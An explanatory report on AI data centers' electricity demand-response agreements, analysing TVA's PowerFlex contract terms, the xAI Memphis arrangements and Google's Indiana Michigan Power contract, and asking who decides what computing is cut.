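# Data-center demand-response agreements and who decides what is cut

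## What demand response is and why AI data centers now sign up for it

Demand response is an arrangement in which an electricity customer reduces or shifts its use on request, usually for payment or a bill credit. A call is the notice that requires the reduction, and a curtailment is the resulting drop in the power the customer takes from the grid. Factories and other large users in the United States have taken part in such programs for decades, while data centers mostly stayed out. Since 2025, however, Google, OpenAI and other companies have agreed with electric utilities to cut the power their data centers draw when the grid is under strain, and some of these agreements cover the training of AI models. Such an agreement gives an outside body some say over how much electricity an AI developer takes, but not necessarily over what the developer computes.

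### Grids built for their worst hours

Utilities can store only a little of the electricity they sell, so supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and planners size power plants and lines for the highest demand they expect. That peak lasts a few hours, on the hottest afternoons or the coldest mornings. Some of the peaks planners prepare for come less than once a year. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), found that average demand was only 53% of peak demand in 22 areas that together cover 95% of the country's summer peak. Much of the equipment therefore stands idle for most of the year, but customers still pay for it.

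Utilities, grid operators and regulators share responsibility for this system. A utility sells the electricity, owns the local wires and in many states also owns power plants. In most of the country, one of seven regional grid operators balances supply and demand and runs the wholesale market. They include PJM (13 states from Illinois to Virginia, plus Washington, D.C.), MISO in the middle of the country and ERCOT in Texas. Much of the Southeast has no grid operator, so large utilities such as Southern Company balance their own areas. A state regulator, usually called a public service or utility commission, approves a utility's rates and customer contracts, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and most wholesale markets. The border between state and federal authority is unclear in places. *Leveraging Large Load Flexibility to Facilitate Access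 to Power While Protecting Customers* (Walsh, Farmer and colleagues, 2026), a brief for state regulators, notes that more and more large customers connect directly to the transmission system, over which FERC has jurisdiction, through procedures that states have traditionally supervised.

Demand-response programs work in much the same way everywhere. A customer enrolls and promises either to cut its power use by a fixed amount when called on or to keep its use within a ceiling, known as its protected demand. When the utility or grid operator expects a shortage, it issues a call with minutes to hours of notice, and the customer cuts its use by whatever means it prefers. The utility then compares the customer's metered use with the ceiling or with a baseline, which is an estimate of what the customer would have used without the call. Finally, the customer typically receives a standing credit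 for being available and sometimes a further sum for the energy it gave up, but it often owes a penalty if it cut too little.

According to FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), customers had 33,272 megawatts (MW) enrolled with the seven grid operators in 2024, enough to cover about 6.5% of peak demand. The share ranged from 1.7% in New England to 10.6% in MISO. Utilities' retail programs had 30,542 MW in 2023, with the largest part coming from industrial customers. Some of that capacity may also be counted in the grid operators' total. Grid operators use demand response to avoid starting costly extra generation or cutting customers off against their will. Some did so in June 2025, when a heat wave pushed demand in the Mid-Atlantic and Northeast close to record levels.

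### Why data centers stayed out, and what changed

Norris and colleagues cite 2012 research at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory which found that a data center could typically shed 10% of its demand within 6 to 15 minutes, but few operators wanted to take part in demand response. Their contracts with customers promise uninterrupted service and carry financial penalties for failure, and the industry's benchmark was "five nines", or 99.999% availability, which allows a little over five minutes of downtime a year. Many buildings also house several tenants, who would have to agree on how to share both the cuts and the rewards. The payments were small compared with the value of the computing, and the programs were designed with factories in mind. St. John reports in *Google’s new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid* that a Department of Energy report in 2024 could still identify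 only one company, Google, that ran US data centers flexibly in response to the grid.

Companies have since stopped insisting on the five-nines benchmark, at least in public. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, recalled that another large company was still defending it at a meeting about a year earlier, but said he did not think anybody was doing so now. Geman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*, reported the remark on the day OpenAI announced its own flexibility program, so McCarrick was not a neutral observer. The benchmark was also always a weaker objection to demand response than it seemed, because it concerns the service users receive. A site can draw less power from the grid and still answer every request if it has generators or batteries, or if it can postpone work that no user is waiting for.

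AI has increased the amount of such work. A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces a new model, and inference is the use of a finished model to answer people's requests. Norris and colleagues quote estimates that training accounts for 30 to 40% of AI's annual power consumption, and inference for about 60% of a model's. Inference has to happen when the user asks, but training can usually wait because the system saves checkpoints, copies of the run's state from which it can resume. An orderly stop therefore loses little except time on very expensive machines, while a sudden stop also loses any work done since the last checkpoint. This makes training a natural candidate for shedding during a call, and a run can go through many calls and still finish, only later.

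None of this would have persuaded operators by itself, since their machines are worth more running than idle, but the wait for a grid connection changed their calculation. Norris and colleagues write that some utilities were reporting delays of 7 to 10 years for large new customers, and that transformer delivery times had grown from under one year in 2020 to between two and five. Part of the delay comes from how utilities study requests. Engineers usually assume that a new customer will draw its maximum in the worst hour of the year, then list every line, transformer and circuit breaker needed to serve it in that hour. A customer that commits to drawing less in the worst hours can make some of those upgrades unnecessary, or at least postpone them, and so connect sooner.

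Data centers agree to be flexible mainly to get power sooner, and the bill credit matters much less. Walsh and colleagues call speed the single strongest incentive. They don't measure this, but decision-makers describe their motives the same way. Michael Terrell, Google's head of advanced energy, told St. John that the value was in securing capacity without waiting for new infrastructure. Astrid Atkinson, who once led the Google teams that kept its services running and now heads the software company Camus Energy, said that flexibility is worth the trouble if the alternative is a five-year wait.

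Traditional demand-response programs recruit existing customers to help the grid through emergencies. Under the newer agreements, a customer commits to cuts before it connects, and the utility plans its system on the assumption that those cuts will happen. Walsh and colleagues insist on this distinction, arguing that a right to curtail only in emergencies is used too rarely to let planners build less. They also want the commitment to last as long as the customer takes service. Norris and colleagues describe a shorter arrangement, in which a customer paying for full service accepts cuts only until the utility has completed the upgrades.

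Data-center demand-response agreements have no common set of terms yet, so the terms of a cut depend on the contract or tariff and on the region. Latitude Media reported in February 2026 that PJM's board had approved a framework under which data centers either bring their own generation or accept early curtailment in exchange for a faster connection. In June, FERC ordered the six grid operators under its jurisdiction (all but ERCOT) to justify or reform their rules for large customers and to develop new transmission services for flexible ones (Khanal, Roh and colleagues 2026, *Shift or curtail?*). That same month, Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, found utilities and developers still looking for shared operating guidelines. The national fast lane that developers had hoped for had not appeared by the end of November, and Allsup (2026), in *Data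 centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*, described the landscape as more fractured than ever.

### How much new demand would fit

The study by Norris and colleagues did a good deal to make the bargain respectable. It asks how much constant new demand the existing system could carry if the newcomers stepped back whenever the total would otherwise exceed what planners had prepared for. For each of the 22 areas the researchers took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and noted the highest summer peak and the highest winter peak. They treated these as the most the system could serve. Then they added a block of new demand, the same in every hour, and counted the energy by which the new total overshot the seasonal peak. If D is existing demand in a given hour, L the new block and P the peak for that season, the curtailment rate over a year is

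(sum over all hours of the larger of 0 and D + L − P) ÷ (8,760 × L)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The last step was to find the L at which this rate, averaged over the nine years, came to a chosen limit. Added up across the 22 areas, the results in gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) were as follows.

| Share of the new customers' annual energy curtailed | New demand that fits | Hours a year with some curtailment | Average length of one curtailment |
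|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

One gigawatt is roughly the power use of 700,000 homes, and 76 GW is about a tenth of the nation's peak demand. In 88% of the hours with cuts, the new customers keep at least half their power.

Norris and colleagues call this a first-order estimate. It leaves out transmission limits and the time power plants need to start up or change output, so the true figure could be well below theirs in a congested area. It also leaves out the reserve plants that utilities keep beyond the highest peak they have met, which pushes the estimate down. The researchers also warn against concluding that the country can do without new power plants. Norris, then a doctoral student, has since taken an energy policy job at Google, which has an obvious interest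 in the result.

Duke has since published a second study, by Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing, that estimates how much money the idea would save. The Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026) give savings of $40 billion to $150 billion over a decade in most scenarios, with 10 to 50% less new capacity of the main type of gas plant. The model does not cover cloud customers' availability requirements or how anyone would enforce a disconnection.

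*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, November 2026) provides a more direct test. It simulates the hourly operation of the grid in 16 regions, with power plants and storage frozen at 2024 levels, and lets the model place new demand where it would need the least curtailment. Two of the three authors work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund. The paper's totals are surprisingly close to Duke's. With 100 GW of new demand, it finds curtailment of 0.5% of annual energy, spread over an average of 146 hours, including 26 in which the cut exceeds half. Duke's 98 GW case has the same 0.5%, spread over 177 hours, including 22 with cuts of more than half.

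The two accounts differ on the worst hours. Johnson and colleagues show that an annual percentage hides how severe those hours are, because losing 0.25% of a year's energy could mean a single 22-hour outage or 175 hours with power cut by one-eighth. In their model, 50 GW of new demand loses less than 0.1% of its energy over the year, yet in 14 of the 16 regions it must drop by more than 90% in at least one hour. The results are worse when the model places data centers where companies have announced them, and the region that includes Virginia then needs curtailment in more than 550 hours a year. An industry alliance including Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA now promotes a figure of roughly 100 GW, which Johnson and colleagues conclude is about twice what their own idealized cases reach within practical limits.

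The finding about how deep the cuts are probably matters more here than the national total. A data center that must cut the power it draws from the grid by 20% can slow or postpone some jobs. One that must cut it by 90% has to shut down nearly everything or supply its own power, which would let it keep computing.

### The decisions inside a curtailment

Saying that a utility "can curtail" a data center combines several decisions that different parties may make. For example, a hypothetical campus normally draws 500 MW. At 2 p.m. on a July day, its operator gets a call saying the campus may take no more than 400 MW from the grid between 4 and 8 p.m. The table shows who might make each decision.

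| Decision | On the invented campus |
|---|---|
| Who calls the cut | The utility, after a warning from the grid operator |
| For what reasons | An expected regional shortage of power, one of the grounds the contract lists |
| How deep and how long | 100 MW for four hours, on two hours' notice |
| Which workloads to shed | The data-center operator slows a training run and leaves inference alone |
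| Who carries it out | The operator's own staff and software |
| What follows refusal | The operator loses its credit and pays a penalty |

The campus gives up only 400 megawatt-hours out of roughly 4.4 million in a year, or about 0.009%, and could answer 27 such calls before reaching the lowest rate in the Duke table. But the cut may be too shallow to earn the best terms. Walsh and colleagues suggest that states should recognize a large customer as flexible only if it can shed at least half of its contracted power within five to ten minutes, for at least four hours at a time, and in at least 2% of the hours in a year. A contract also has to settle how soon one call may follow another, because a four-hour limit gives the customer little protection if the utility can issue a new call minutes after the first one ends.

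The fourth decision, about which computing to shed, is the hardest for an outsider to see or influence. Khanal and colleagues observe that a grid operator sees only the net power a site draws at its connection point, and cannot tell a paused training job from a generator running behind the meter. If the invented campus had started 100 MW of its own generators at four o'clock, the utility's meter would have shown the same 400 MW and every machine would have kept working. The company named on the power contract may also not be the one that decides. The building's owner, the data-center operator and the AI lab using the machines may be three separate firms, and the utility may have a contract with only one of them.

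The party that calls for a power cut sometimes carries it out itself. Idaho Power can remotely disconnect certain customers with dense computing equipment on summer weekday afternoons and evenings, for up to 225 hours a year. It must give two hours' notice, and each disconnection can last at most ten hours. NASUCA (2025), the national association of state consumer advocates, lists this among its examples of mandatory flexibility. The utility has no say over the order in which the customer winds down its jobs during the notice period.

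These distinctions affect whether demand response could serve as a stop lever, meaning a power held by someone other than the data-center operator or the AI lab to halt a chosen computation and keep it halted. On the invented campus, the utility makes the first decision and, within limits the contract fixed in advance, the second and third. It could not call for a cut because it objected to the model being trained, it could not choose which job to pause, and its authority would end at eight o'clock until the next shortage. The consequence of refusal might matter just as much. An operator that risks only a penalty can compare that sum with the value of four more hours of training at full power and decide to pay.

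## Who may call a cut, and for what reasons: interruptible power contracts

On the invented campus, the utility called a cut because it expected a regional shortage. Interruptible contracts differ in who judges whether a shortage is coming. Some leave that to the utility, while others require a separate grid operator to declare an emergency. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility that serves roughly 10 million people across seven states, makes the judgment itself. PowerFlex, its standard contract for large flexible customers, gives it very broad discretion. TVA's terms also matter directly to AI because its grid supplies the Memphis data centers of xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk.

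### A bitcoin miner's contract

TVA keeps the names of its demand-response customers confidential, but one PowerFlex contract became public because the customer's parent company had to inform its shareholders. GRIID's *Form 8-K* (2024), filed with US securities regulators that August, reports that its subsidiary AVA Data LLC signed TVA's *PowerFlex Agreement* on July 31. GRIID mined bitcoin. CleanSpark, which was buying GRIID at the time, listed Lenoir City, Tennessee, as one of GRIID's four mining sites, and the town sells AVA Data its power.

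A bitcoin miner can stop its machines at almost any moment and lose little beyond the earnings of the idle hours, whereas an AI training run that stops between checkpoints loses the work done since the last one. AVA Data chose the shortest notice on offer and a block of 96 hours a year, both of which an AI developer might well refuse. The rules on who may call a cut, and why, are a better guide to what other customers face, because TVA puts them in standard terms attached to the agreement. The same wording appears in TVA's *PowerFlex Agreement* with Union Data, another GRIID subsidiary, which buys its power from the Knoxville Utilities Board.

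AVA Data's contract is with both TVA and Lenoir City, which buys all its power from TVA and resells it. AVA Data remains the city's customer, and PowerFlex credits and charges appear on the city's bill, but TVA alone is responsible for calling cuts. The agreement runs until September 30, 2029, unless a party ends it sooner. To qualify for PowerFlex, according to TVA EnergyRight's *Flex your power and save with PowerFlex*, a site needs a contract for at least 1 MW and an average of 500 kilowatts (kW) that it could give up during peak hours.

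### Emergency calls and capacity calls

TVA can interrupt a PowerFlex customer's power to protect the reliability of its system, which it calls an emergency interruption. If the customer has also signed up for capacity interruptions, TVA can interrupt its power just to reduce demand. AVA Data accepted both kinds of interruption.

| | Emergency interruption | Capacity interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | TVA judges it necessary or appropriate for the reliability of its system, or any part of it | TVA judges it necessary or appropriate to reduce demand on its system, or any part of it |
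| Minimum notice AVA Data chose | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Other notice periods on offer | 30 or 60 minutes | 4 or 12 hours |
| Length of one interruption | No limit | 2 to 4 hours |
| Frequency | No limit | Once per calendar day |
| Hours in a year | No limit | 96 (the smallest option is 24) |
| Power AVA Data may keep | 750 kW | 750 kW |

TVA decides "in its sole judgment" whether either ground applies, so AVA Data cannot refuse a call by arguing that the grid had power to spare. But the definitions still require an emergency to concern reliability, and a worry about what the customer's computers are calculating is not, on its face, a reliability concern. American courts generally read a duty of good faith into discretion of this kind, so TVA would have a weak case if it called an emergency it did not believe in.

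The condition for a capacity call is much looser. TVA only has to think it appropriate to reduce demand on its system, which any interruption would do. A hot afternoon when power was expensive but plentiful would seem to qualify. The 96-hour limit protects the customer here. It allows 24 four-hour interruptions, or about 1.1% of the year, roughly half of the 2% that Walsh and colleagues would require before a state recognized a large customer as flexible.

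Emergency interruptions count toward the 96 hours that limit TVA's capacity calls each fiscal year, which starts on October 1. If TVA interrupts AVA Data for 60 hours of emergencies, it has 36 hours left for capacity calls that year. TVA rounds each interruption up to a whole hour when counting, so one lasting two hours and ten minutes counts as three. Once the 96 hours are used up, TVA cannot make another capacity call until the next October, but it can still interrupt service for emergencies.

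The customer has no comparable protection against a long emergency. An interruption ends when TVA gives notice, and the contract expressly rules out any limit on how often emergencies occur or how long they last. If TVA thinks conditions allow, it may telephone during an interruption to let the customer take more power for a while, and it then leaves that period out of the customer's score, but it has no duty to offer this relief. Under the contract, TVA could hold AVA Data at 750 kW for weeks. Grid emergencies rarely last nearly that long, so this right would matter only in a very unusual crisis, or if TVA stretched the meaning of reliability.

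TVA can also respond to a problem in one part of its system, and the interruption clauses do not require it to interrupt every participant at once. If a transmission line near one site were overloaded, TVA could interrupt that site alone. This is useful for managing the grid, and it is also the PowerFlex feature that comes closest to giving TVA power over a particular data center.

TVA pays more for shorter notice and for more hours of interruption. A customer that accepts five minutes' notice of an emergency earns a monthly credit of $4.76 for each kilowatt it makes available, compared with $3.24 for one that requires an hour. Capacity hours earn a further credit. With AVA Data's notice periods, that credit is $0.40 per kilowatt for 24 hours a year and $4.71 for 96, nearly twelve times as much for four times the hours. This is consistent with Walsh and colleagues' argument that utilities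 cannot plan around rights they will seldom use. TVA already has unlimited emergency hours, and a small block of capacity hours adds little that it can rely on.

### What the customer still decides

AVA Data chose the notice periods, the block of hours and its own protected demand, the 750 kW it may keep during an interruption, when it signed the contract. A customer can set different protected levels for summer, winter and the months between, and a higher level for capacity calls than for emergencies, but AVA Data chose 750 kW for all of them.

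The customer also decides how to reduce its load to that level. It must have a Load Reduction Plan describing the steps it will take to curtail safely and effectively, and must update or confirm the plan by June 1 and December 1 each year. An authorized representative certifies the plan, which must be acceptable to TVA, although TVA's acceptance is not a judgment on whether the plan will work. TVA EnergyRight advertises these plans as customized to each business. Its examples, from heavy industry, include shutting down electrolyzers, lowering furnaces and suspending crushing and grinding. A data center's plan could instead list a training run or a group of inference servers to cut.

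It is very unlikely that TVA could use its right to reject a plan as a way to decide which job stops first. The plan exists to bring the metered power below the protected level, and TVA would have trouble explaining why it preferred one way of doing that to another. The possibility remains only because the contract sets no criteria for what is "acceptable".

TVA calls for a cut by telephone. It tries each number the customer has supplied, but has no obligation to keep trying if nobody answers. AVA Data's own staff or software must then reduce the load. TVA can read the power meter remotely and see within minutes whether the customer has complied, but the agreement provides for no remote switch of the kind Idaho Power uses. AVA Data bears the loss if a cut damages its equipment or business, because it released TVA and the city from liability. For an AI lab, that loss would include the cost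 of any training work it failed to save.

### How TVA scores a cut

After each interruption TVA calculates a performance factor:

performance factor (%) = (1 − average overrun ÷ protected demand) × 100

The overrun is how far the customer's power, metered every five minutes, exceeds its protected demand. Suppose a site on AVA Data's terms normally draws 10,750 kW. TVA makes a call, and the site drops to 825 kW and stays there, 75 kW above its protected demand of 750 kW. Its score is (1 − 75/750) × 100, or 90%. TVA's threshold is 97%, so this customer's overrun can average no more than 22.5 kW.

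The site in this example has shed 9,925 of the 10,000 kW it owed, more than 99%, and still falls short. The formula divides the overrun by the power the customer may keep, called its protected demand, regardless of how much it cut. The same 75 kW overrun would score 98.5% if the site had protected 5,000 kW. The formula is strictest for a customer that promises to cut to zero. TVA then treats the protected demand as 1 kW to avoid dividing by zero, so an average overrun of more than 30 watts, about what a few light bulbs use, brings the score below 97%.

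If a customer scores below 97% in an emergency interruption, TVA may raise its emergency protected demand to the average power it drew while over the limit. TVA may do the same if the customer exceeded the limit by any amount for more than six five-minute intervals. In the example, the protected demand would rise from 750 to 825 kW. TVA may also raise the level for capacity interruptions to match. If a customer fails only in capacity interruptions, TVA can adjust that level only after four scores below 97% within twelve months. The customer can ask for its old level back but must show that it can score 100% in an interruption of the same kind. TVA may run a test to check this.

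This sanction is odd for anyone who wants to stop a computation, because a customer that cuts too little is allowed to keep more power next time, though its credit falls because it has less to offer. In the extreme case, a site that ignored an emergency call and kept drawing 10,750 kW could have its protected demand reset to 10,750 kW, leaving nothing to interrupt. TVA does not have to make the adjustment, and could leave the level at 750 kW and charge the site for each further failure. But the adjustment fits the program's purpose, which is to give TVA an accurate idea of how much demand it can remove.

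### Credits, charges and the way out

TVA uses the same measurements to calculate monthly credits, which apply to the average power above the protected level during peak hours. Under the options AVA Data chose, the credits total $10.46 per kilowatt: $4.76 for emergencies, $4.71 for capacity and $0.99 for signing before October 2024, excluding some smaller credits for early customers. If the 10,750 kW site ran steadily, it would earn at least $104,600 a month, whether or not TVA called a cut. It would also receive ten cents for every kilowatt-hour it gave up during each interruption, or close to $4,000 for a four-hour cut.

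A customer that exceeds its limit owes at least 15 cents for every kilowatt-hour above it, and more if TVA's cost of supplying the last 100 MW in that hour was higher. It also owes a demand charge, which for a customer like AVA Data is the monthly credit rate multiplied by its largest half-hour overrun. The 75 kW overrun would cost about $830 if it lasted four hours. Refusing the call altogether would cost at least $110,600, slightly more than a month's credit. That refusal would score minus 1,233% under the formula, and for any score below 50% TVA may also halve the monthly credit until the customer shows that it can comply fully. TVA treats the protected demand as the agreed maximum during the interruption, so the power contract's ordinary charges for exceeding that maximum can also apply.

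A customer that signed up only for emergency cuts faces a stiffer penalty formula. It pays twice its credit rate on the worst half hour, and if it scores below 97%, it pays again for any overrun in the first five minutes. TVA also tests these customers for at most an hour, no more than once every other fiscal year. The test brings no charges, but if the customer scores low, TVA can adjust its protected demand, and the score counts under the termination clause.

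Ending the PowerFlex agreement would not in itself cut off AVA Data's electricity. The agreement supplements a separate power contract with Lenoir City, which neither the city nor AVA Data can end while PowerFlex is in force. When PowerFlex ends, the customer loses its credits and TVA loses its right to call cuts under the program. However, an unpaid PowerFlex charge counts as an unpaid power bill, and the city may suspend service under its own rules. A customer that refused calls and didn't pay the resulting charges could therefore lose its supply, but the suspension would be for the debt, and paying it would presumably settle the matter.

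### When somebody else declares the emergency

Consumers Energy, a utility in Michigan, offers an interruptible provision called GI2. The grid operator MISO, which does not sell the customer its electricity, triggers the provision by declaring an emergency, so the utility has no discretion over the trigger. Under PowerFlex, by contrast, one organization assesses the condition of the grid, decides that it needs a cut and telephones the customer.

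Even with that separation, MISO's staff have to use judgment to forecast demand, estimate which power plants might fail and decide when to move from a warning to an emergency. But they follow published procedures and make these decisions for a whole region or a large part of one. A declaration affects power plants, utilities and neighboring grids, and MISO has to account for it to all of them. A customer on GI2 can look up whether MISO declared an emergency on a given day. If it did not, the customer can cite that fact to dispute any demand to cut its power under the provision. AVA Data, by contrast, would have to show that TVA misused its judgment, which is a far harder argument to win.

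The difference would matter most to someone who wanted to use a power contract against one data center. Under PowerFlex, that person would need to persuade TVA's staff that a cut was appropriate for reliability somewhere on the system. Under GI2, the utility could not quietly loosen the condition for a cut, because MISO would have to declare an emergency for a whole region, and most of the unrelated customers there would notice.

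Requiring a declared emergency also makes the program less useful to the utility. An overloaded transformer may threaten one town without creating a regional emergency, and power may be very expensive for days before the grid operator declares one. A utility that can call cuts only after a declaration has to handle both problems some other way. TVA's broader wording allows cuts in both cases, and the $10.46 per kilowatt that a customer receives each month partly pays for that broader right.

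TVA could not easily copy the Michigan arrangement. It has no grid operator above it, so TVA itself would declare an emergency in the Tennessee Valley. A contract could still limit its discretion by tying interruptions to something customers can check, such as a published alert level or a minimum level of reserve generation. PowerFlex has no such condition. TVA may share forecasts with its customers, but it can call an interruption without having forecast one.

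### xAI in Memphis

xAI opened its first Memphis data center, Colossus, in 2024 and asked the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), for 150 MW. MLGW buys its power from TVA, whose board had to approve a load of that size. A week before the vote, Hardiman (2024), in *TVA board to vote on powering xAI*, reported that the company planned to be "fully interruptible", meaning that it would cut its load to nothing when the grid was under stress. The claim came from one unnamed person familiar with the company's thinking, and it described a plan.

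The board approved the 150 MW on November 7, 2024. TVA's chief executive, Jeff Lyash, said that day that TVA was requiring xAI to develop a demand-response program and that xAI had committed to install Megapacks, which are large Tesla batteries, according to WKMS's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). Once the facility was complete, xAI would also have to demonstrate that it could curtail its load within 30 minutes of a request from TVA. Lyash did not say how much load would be cut, how long a cut could last or what would happen if xAI refused.

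The 30-minute figure also doesn't show which program xAI joined, or whether it joined a standard one at all. Both PowerFlex and a separate TVA program run by the energy company Enel X offer 30 minutes' notice. According to Enel X's *Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) Demand Response Frequently Asked Questions*, the Enel X program operates only between 5 a.m. and 8 p.m. The two programs would therefore give TVA quite different rights over a data center that trains models overnight. If xAI did sign a PowerFlex contract with a protected demand of zero, the 30-watt margin would apply to a 150 MW site.

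The arrangement faced an early test within weeks. In January 2025 the site was still waiting for a new substation, and Fortune (2025) reported that xAI was running temporary generators while MLGW reviewed its request for a second 150 MW. A cold spell later that month raised demand across the region. Doug McGowen, the head of MLGW, said xAI was taking no more than 50 MW and would be asked to "dial back" if demand rose very high (WKNO, 2025). TVA asked the public to save power voluntarily, and at 8 a.m. on January 22 it delivered 35,319 MW, the most in its history according to MLGW (2025).

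TVA and MLGW had said they would use demand response during the cold spell. Public accounts do not establish whether TVA called on xAI that morning, or whether xAI cut anything. The site's 50 MW was about 0.14% of the peak, too small a share for the grid's survival to be evidence of either. Public records show no later call to xAI.

Daily Memphian's *Tennessee Valley Authority won't say who limits power use* reports that TVA rejected the newspaper's freedom-of-information request for the names of demand-response participants, saying the information was confidential. TVA releases only limited figures on how much power its roughly 500 industrial participants shed. Outsiders cannot find out who takes part unless customers announce their own arrangements, as Google has done with TVA. One argument for connecting xAI was the promise that it would reduce its power use when Memphis households needed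 the electricity, but residents have no way to check whether it has.

The site has since grown far beyond the original request. In August 2025, Hardiman reported in *TVA likely to be backup power for xAI* that McGowen expected MLGW to supply only a small amount of xAI's power and thought TVA might not supply a lot either. xAI kept building its own supply, and a satellite image from July 2026 showed 720 Megapacks at the Memphis hub, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. Batteries on that scale make it easier to answer a call to cut grid power without stopping the machines.

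xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX and goes by the name SpaceXAI. On August 20, 2026, TVA's board approved more than 100 MW for MZX Tech, the affiliate that owns the site of a second data center, Colossus 2. The terms are secret, as Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes. On November 29 Musk announced a connection to TVA's high-voltage network that would bring "almost a gigawatt" of extra power. TVA publicly welcomed SpaceX aboard and mentioned large-scale battery storage at the site, but neither side immediately answered questions about the terms, according to Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026). The gigawatt remains Musk's figure.

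One publicly known change is that MZX Tech is a direct customer of TVA, with no city utility in between. In Lenoir City, TVA calls the interruptions and the city controls the supply. At Colossus 2, TVA would do both, and it could be the one to suspend service over an unpaid bill. TVA has also introduced a new tariff for very large customers, and in November it reported a $1.7 billion data-center deal under that tariff (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*). A bitcoin miner's contract from 2024 may therefore be an imperfect guide to what SpaceXAI signed.

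### What federal ownership adds

Under PowerFlex, TVA acts as a party to a contract, and it has the right to interrupt AVA Data because AVA Data signed the agreement. TVA also belongs to the federal government. Congress created it in 1933, the president appoints its board, and the PowerFlex agreement describes it as an agency and instrumentality of the United States. A call from TVA is in that sense a call from the government, but the clause that allows it is about reliability and does not give TVA power to supervise computing. TVA also has no general mandate to regulate AI.

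Federal ownership does change who oversees TVA. Its rates are set by its own board rather than a state commission. At the August meeting where the board approved the load for Colossus 2, it also raised the rate for data centers above 5 MW by 10%. TVA therefore writes the terms, approves the customer and calls the interruptions, with less outside review than Consumers Energy would face. TVA is subject to freedom-of-information law because it is federal, but its list of participants is still not public.

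The contract also lists injunctions and administrative orders among the events beyond TVA's control that may interrupt the supply, and AVA Data has released TVA from liability for such interruptions. If a court or another agency lawfully ordered TVA to stop supplying a site, the customer would have little claim against TVA for obeying. The court or agency would still need its own legal authority to issue the order, because the clause only protects TVA from liability.

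TVA has more freedom to set terms before a customer connects. Lyash told reporters in 2024 that TVA had an obligation to serve and could not simply refuse MLGW's request, but that it could decide when to supply the power and on what conditions. TVA used that discretion to obtain the batteries and the 30-minute commitment from xAI, both of which concern the grid. Once a customer has signed, TVA can enforce only what the contract contains, which in PowerFlex is a limit on the kilowatts passing through the meter.

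## How much of the load is covered: Google's contract with Indiana Michigan Power

AVA Data may keep using 750 kW during an interruption, whatever the size of its site, so under the same terms a call from TVA could stop almost every machine at a large data center. Other contracts cover much less of the load. Google has agreed to let Indiana Michigan Power (I&M) interrupt part of the demand at its data center in Fort Wayne, Indiana. An engineer who reviewed the contract for a consumer group testified that the required cut was only a small percentage of the facility's load.

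I&M, a subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP), filed the contract with the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission on July 30, 2025, and the commission approved it on April 29, 2026. The commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026) outlines the terms and the testimony for and against them. Google had announced an initial $2 billion investment in Fort Wayne in April 2024, and I&M connected the site that November. The data center was therefore already running when the companies asked for approval, although Google was still expanding it, so the deal differs from agreements in which a customer accepts cuts to get its first connection sooner.

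Google builds and runs the facility and develops AI models, roles that are often split among an owner, a data-center operator and an AI lab. However, the party to the contract is a special purpose entity, a separate company that Google uses for this deal.

### Capacity for the grid and cuts at the data center

Under the first half of the contract, the Clean Capacity Arrangement, Google, which buys clean power on a large scale, will transfer some of the generating capacity it controls to I&M. This half doesn't involve cutting any load. PJM requires utilities to secure enough capacity, well in advance, to cover their customers' peak demand plus a reserve. Many utilities buy that capacity in PJM's auctions, but I&M submits its own Fixed Resource Requirement plan, which lists the resources it will rely on. I&M will use the capacity from Google in that plan.

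Google transfers accredited capacity to I&M, which is the amount PJM lets a resource count toward the requirement. PJM bases that amount on how much the resource contributes when the grid is most likely to run short, so a solar farm counts for far less than the rating of its panels. Google proposes resources on a fixed schedule and tells I&M their names, locations and expected accredited capacity. I&M can approve a resource, reject it or ask for more information. If a project is late, loses some of its accreditation or fails to perform, Google bears the cost, and it must post security in case it can't pay. Google receives a bill credit for the capacity but still pays the ordinary demand charges in I&M's industrial tariff.

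The second half of the contract is demand response at Fort Wayne. Power Magazine's *Google, I&M Strike Landmark Deal to Share Clean Capacity* described it as designed for the site's AI workloads. T&D World's *I&M and Google Submit Joint Contract Proposal Focused on Demand Response* (2025) reported that Google would adjust or shift its electricity use when demand was high. In its own announcement, Indiana Michigan Power (2025) said the structure fitted Google's operating capabilities.

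The contract helps I&M meet peak demand in two ways, by cutting Google's load and by adding capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data center adds 500 MW to I&M's peak and must shed 50 MW when called. I&M still has to plan for the other 450 MW, and capacity from Google can cover some or all of it. The small cut may then be enough for I&M. The more capacity Google provides, the less reason I&M has to ask for a deeper cut.

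### Two programs in one appendix

Appendix B of the contract contains two demand-response programs. Caleb Loveman, I&M's regulatory manager, described both to the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission, as did Kaleb Lantrip, an analyst at the Indiana Office of Utility Consumer Counselor, which represents the state's ratepayers. Neither published the main figures.

| | Peak-shaving service | PJM emergency program |
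|---|---|---|
| Who calls Google | I&M | I&M |
| Occasion | I&M's discretion, within agreed limits | A program that qualifies under PJM's emergency rules |
| Start | A set PJM delivery year | The start of the contract |
| Reward | Credits | Credits |
| Failure to cut | A penalty for each failed event | Consequences the order does not specify |

I&M can call on the peak-shaving service without waiting for an emergency, probably because of how utilities in PJM incur costs. Their capacity and transmission obligations depend heavily on how much power their customers use in a few of the busiest hours of the year, and nobody knows for certain which hours those are until they have passed. A utility that wants to lower its share has to guess the hours and call for cuts in advance. These calls resemble TVA's capacity interruptions more than its emergency ones.

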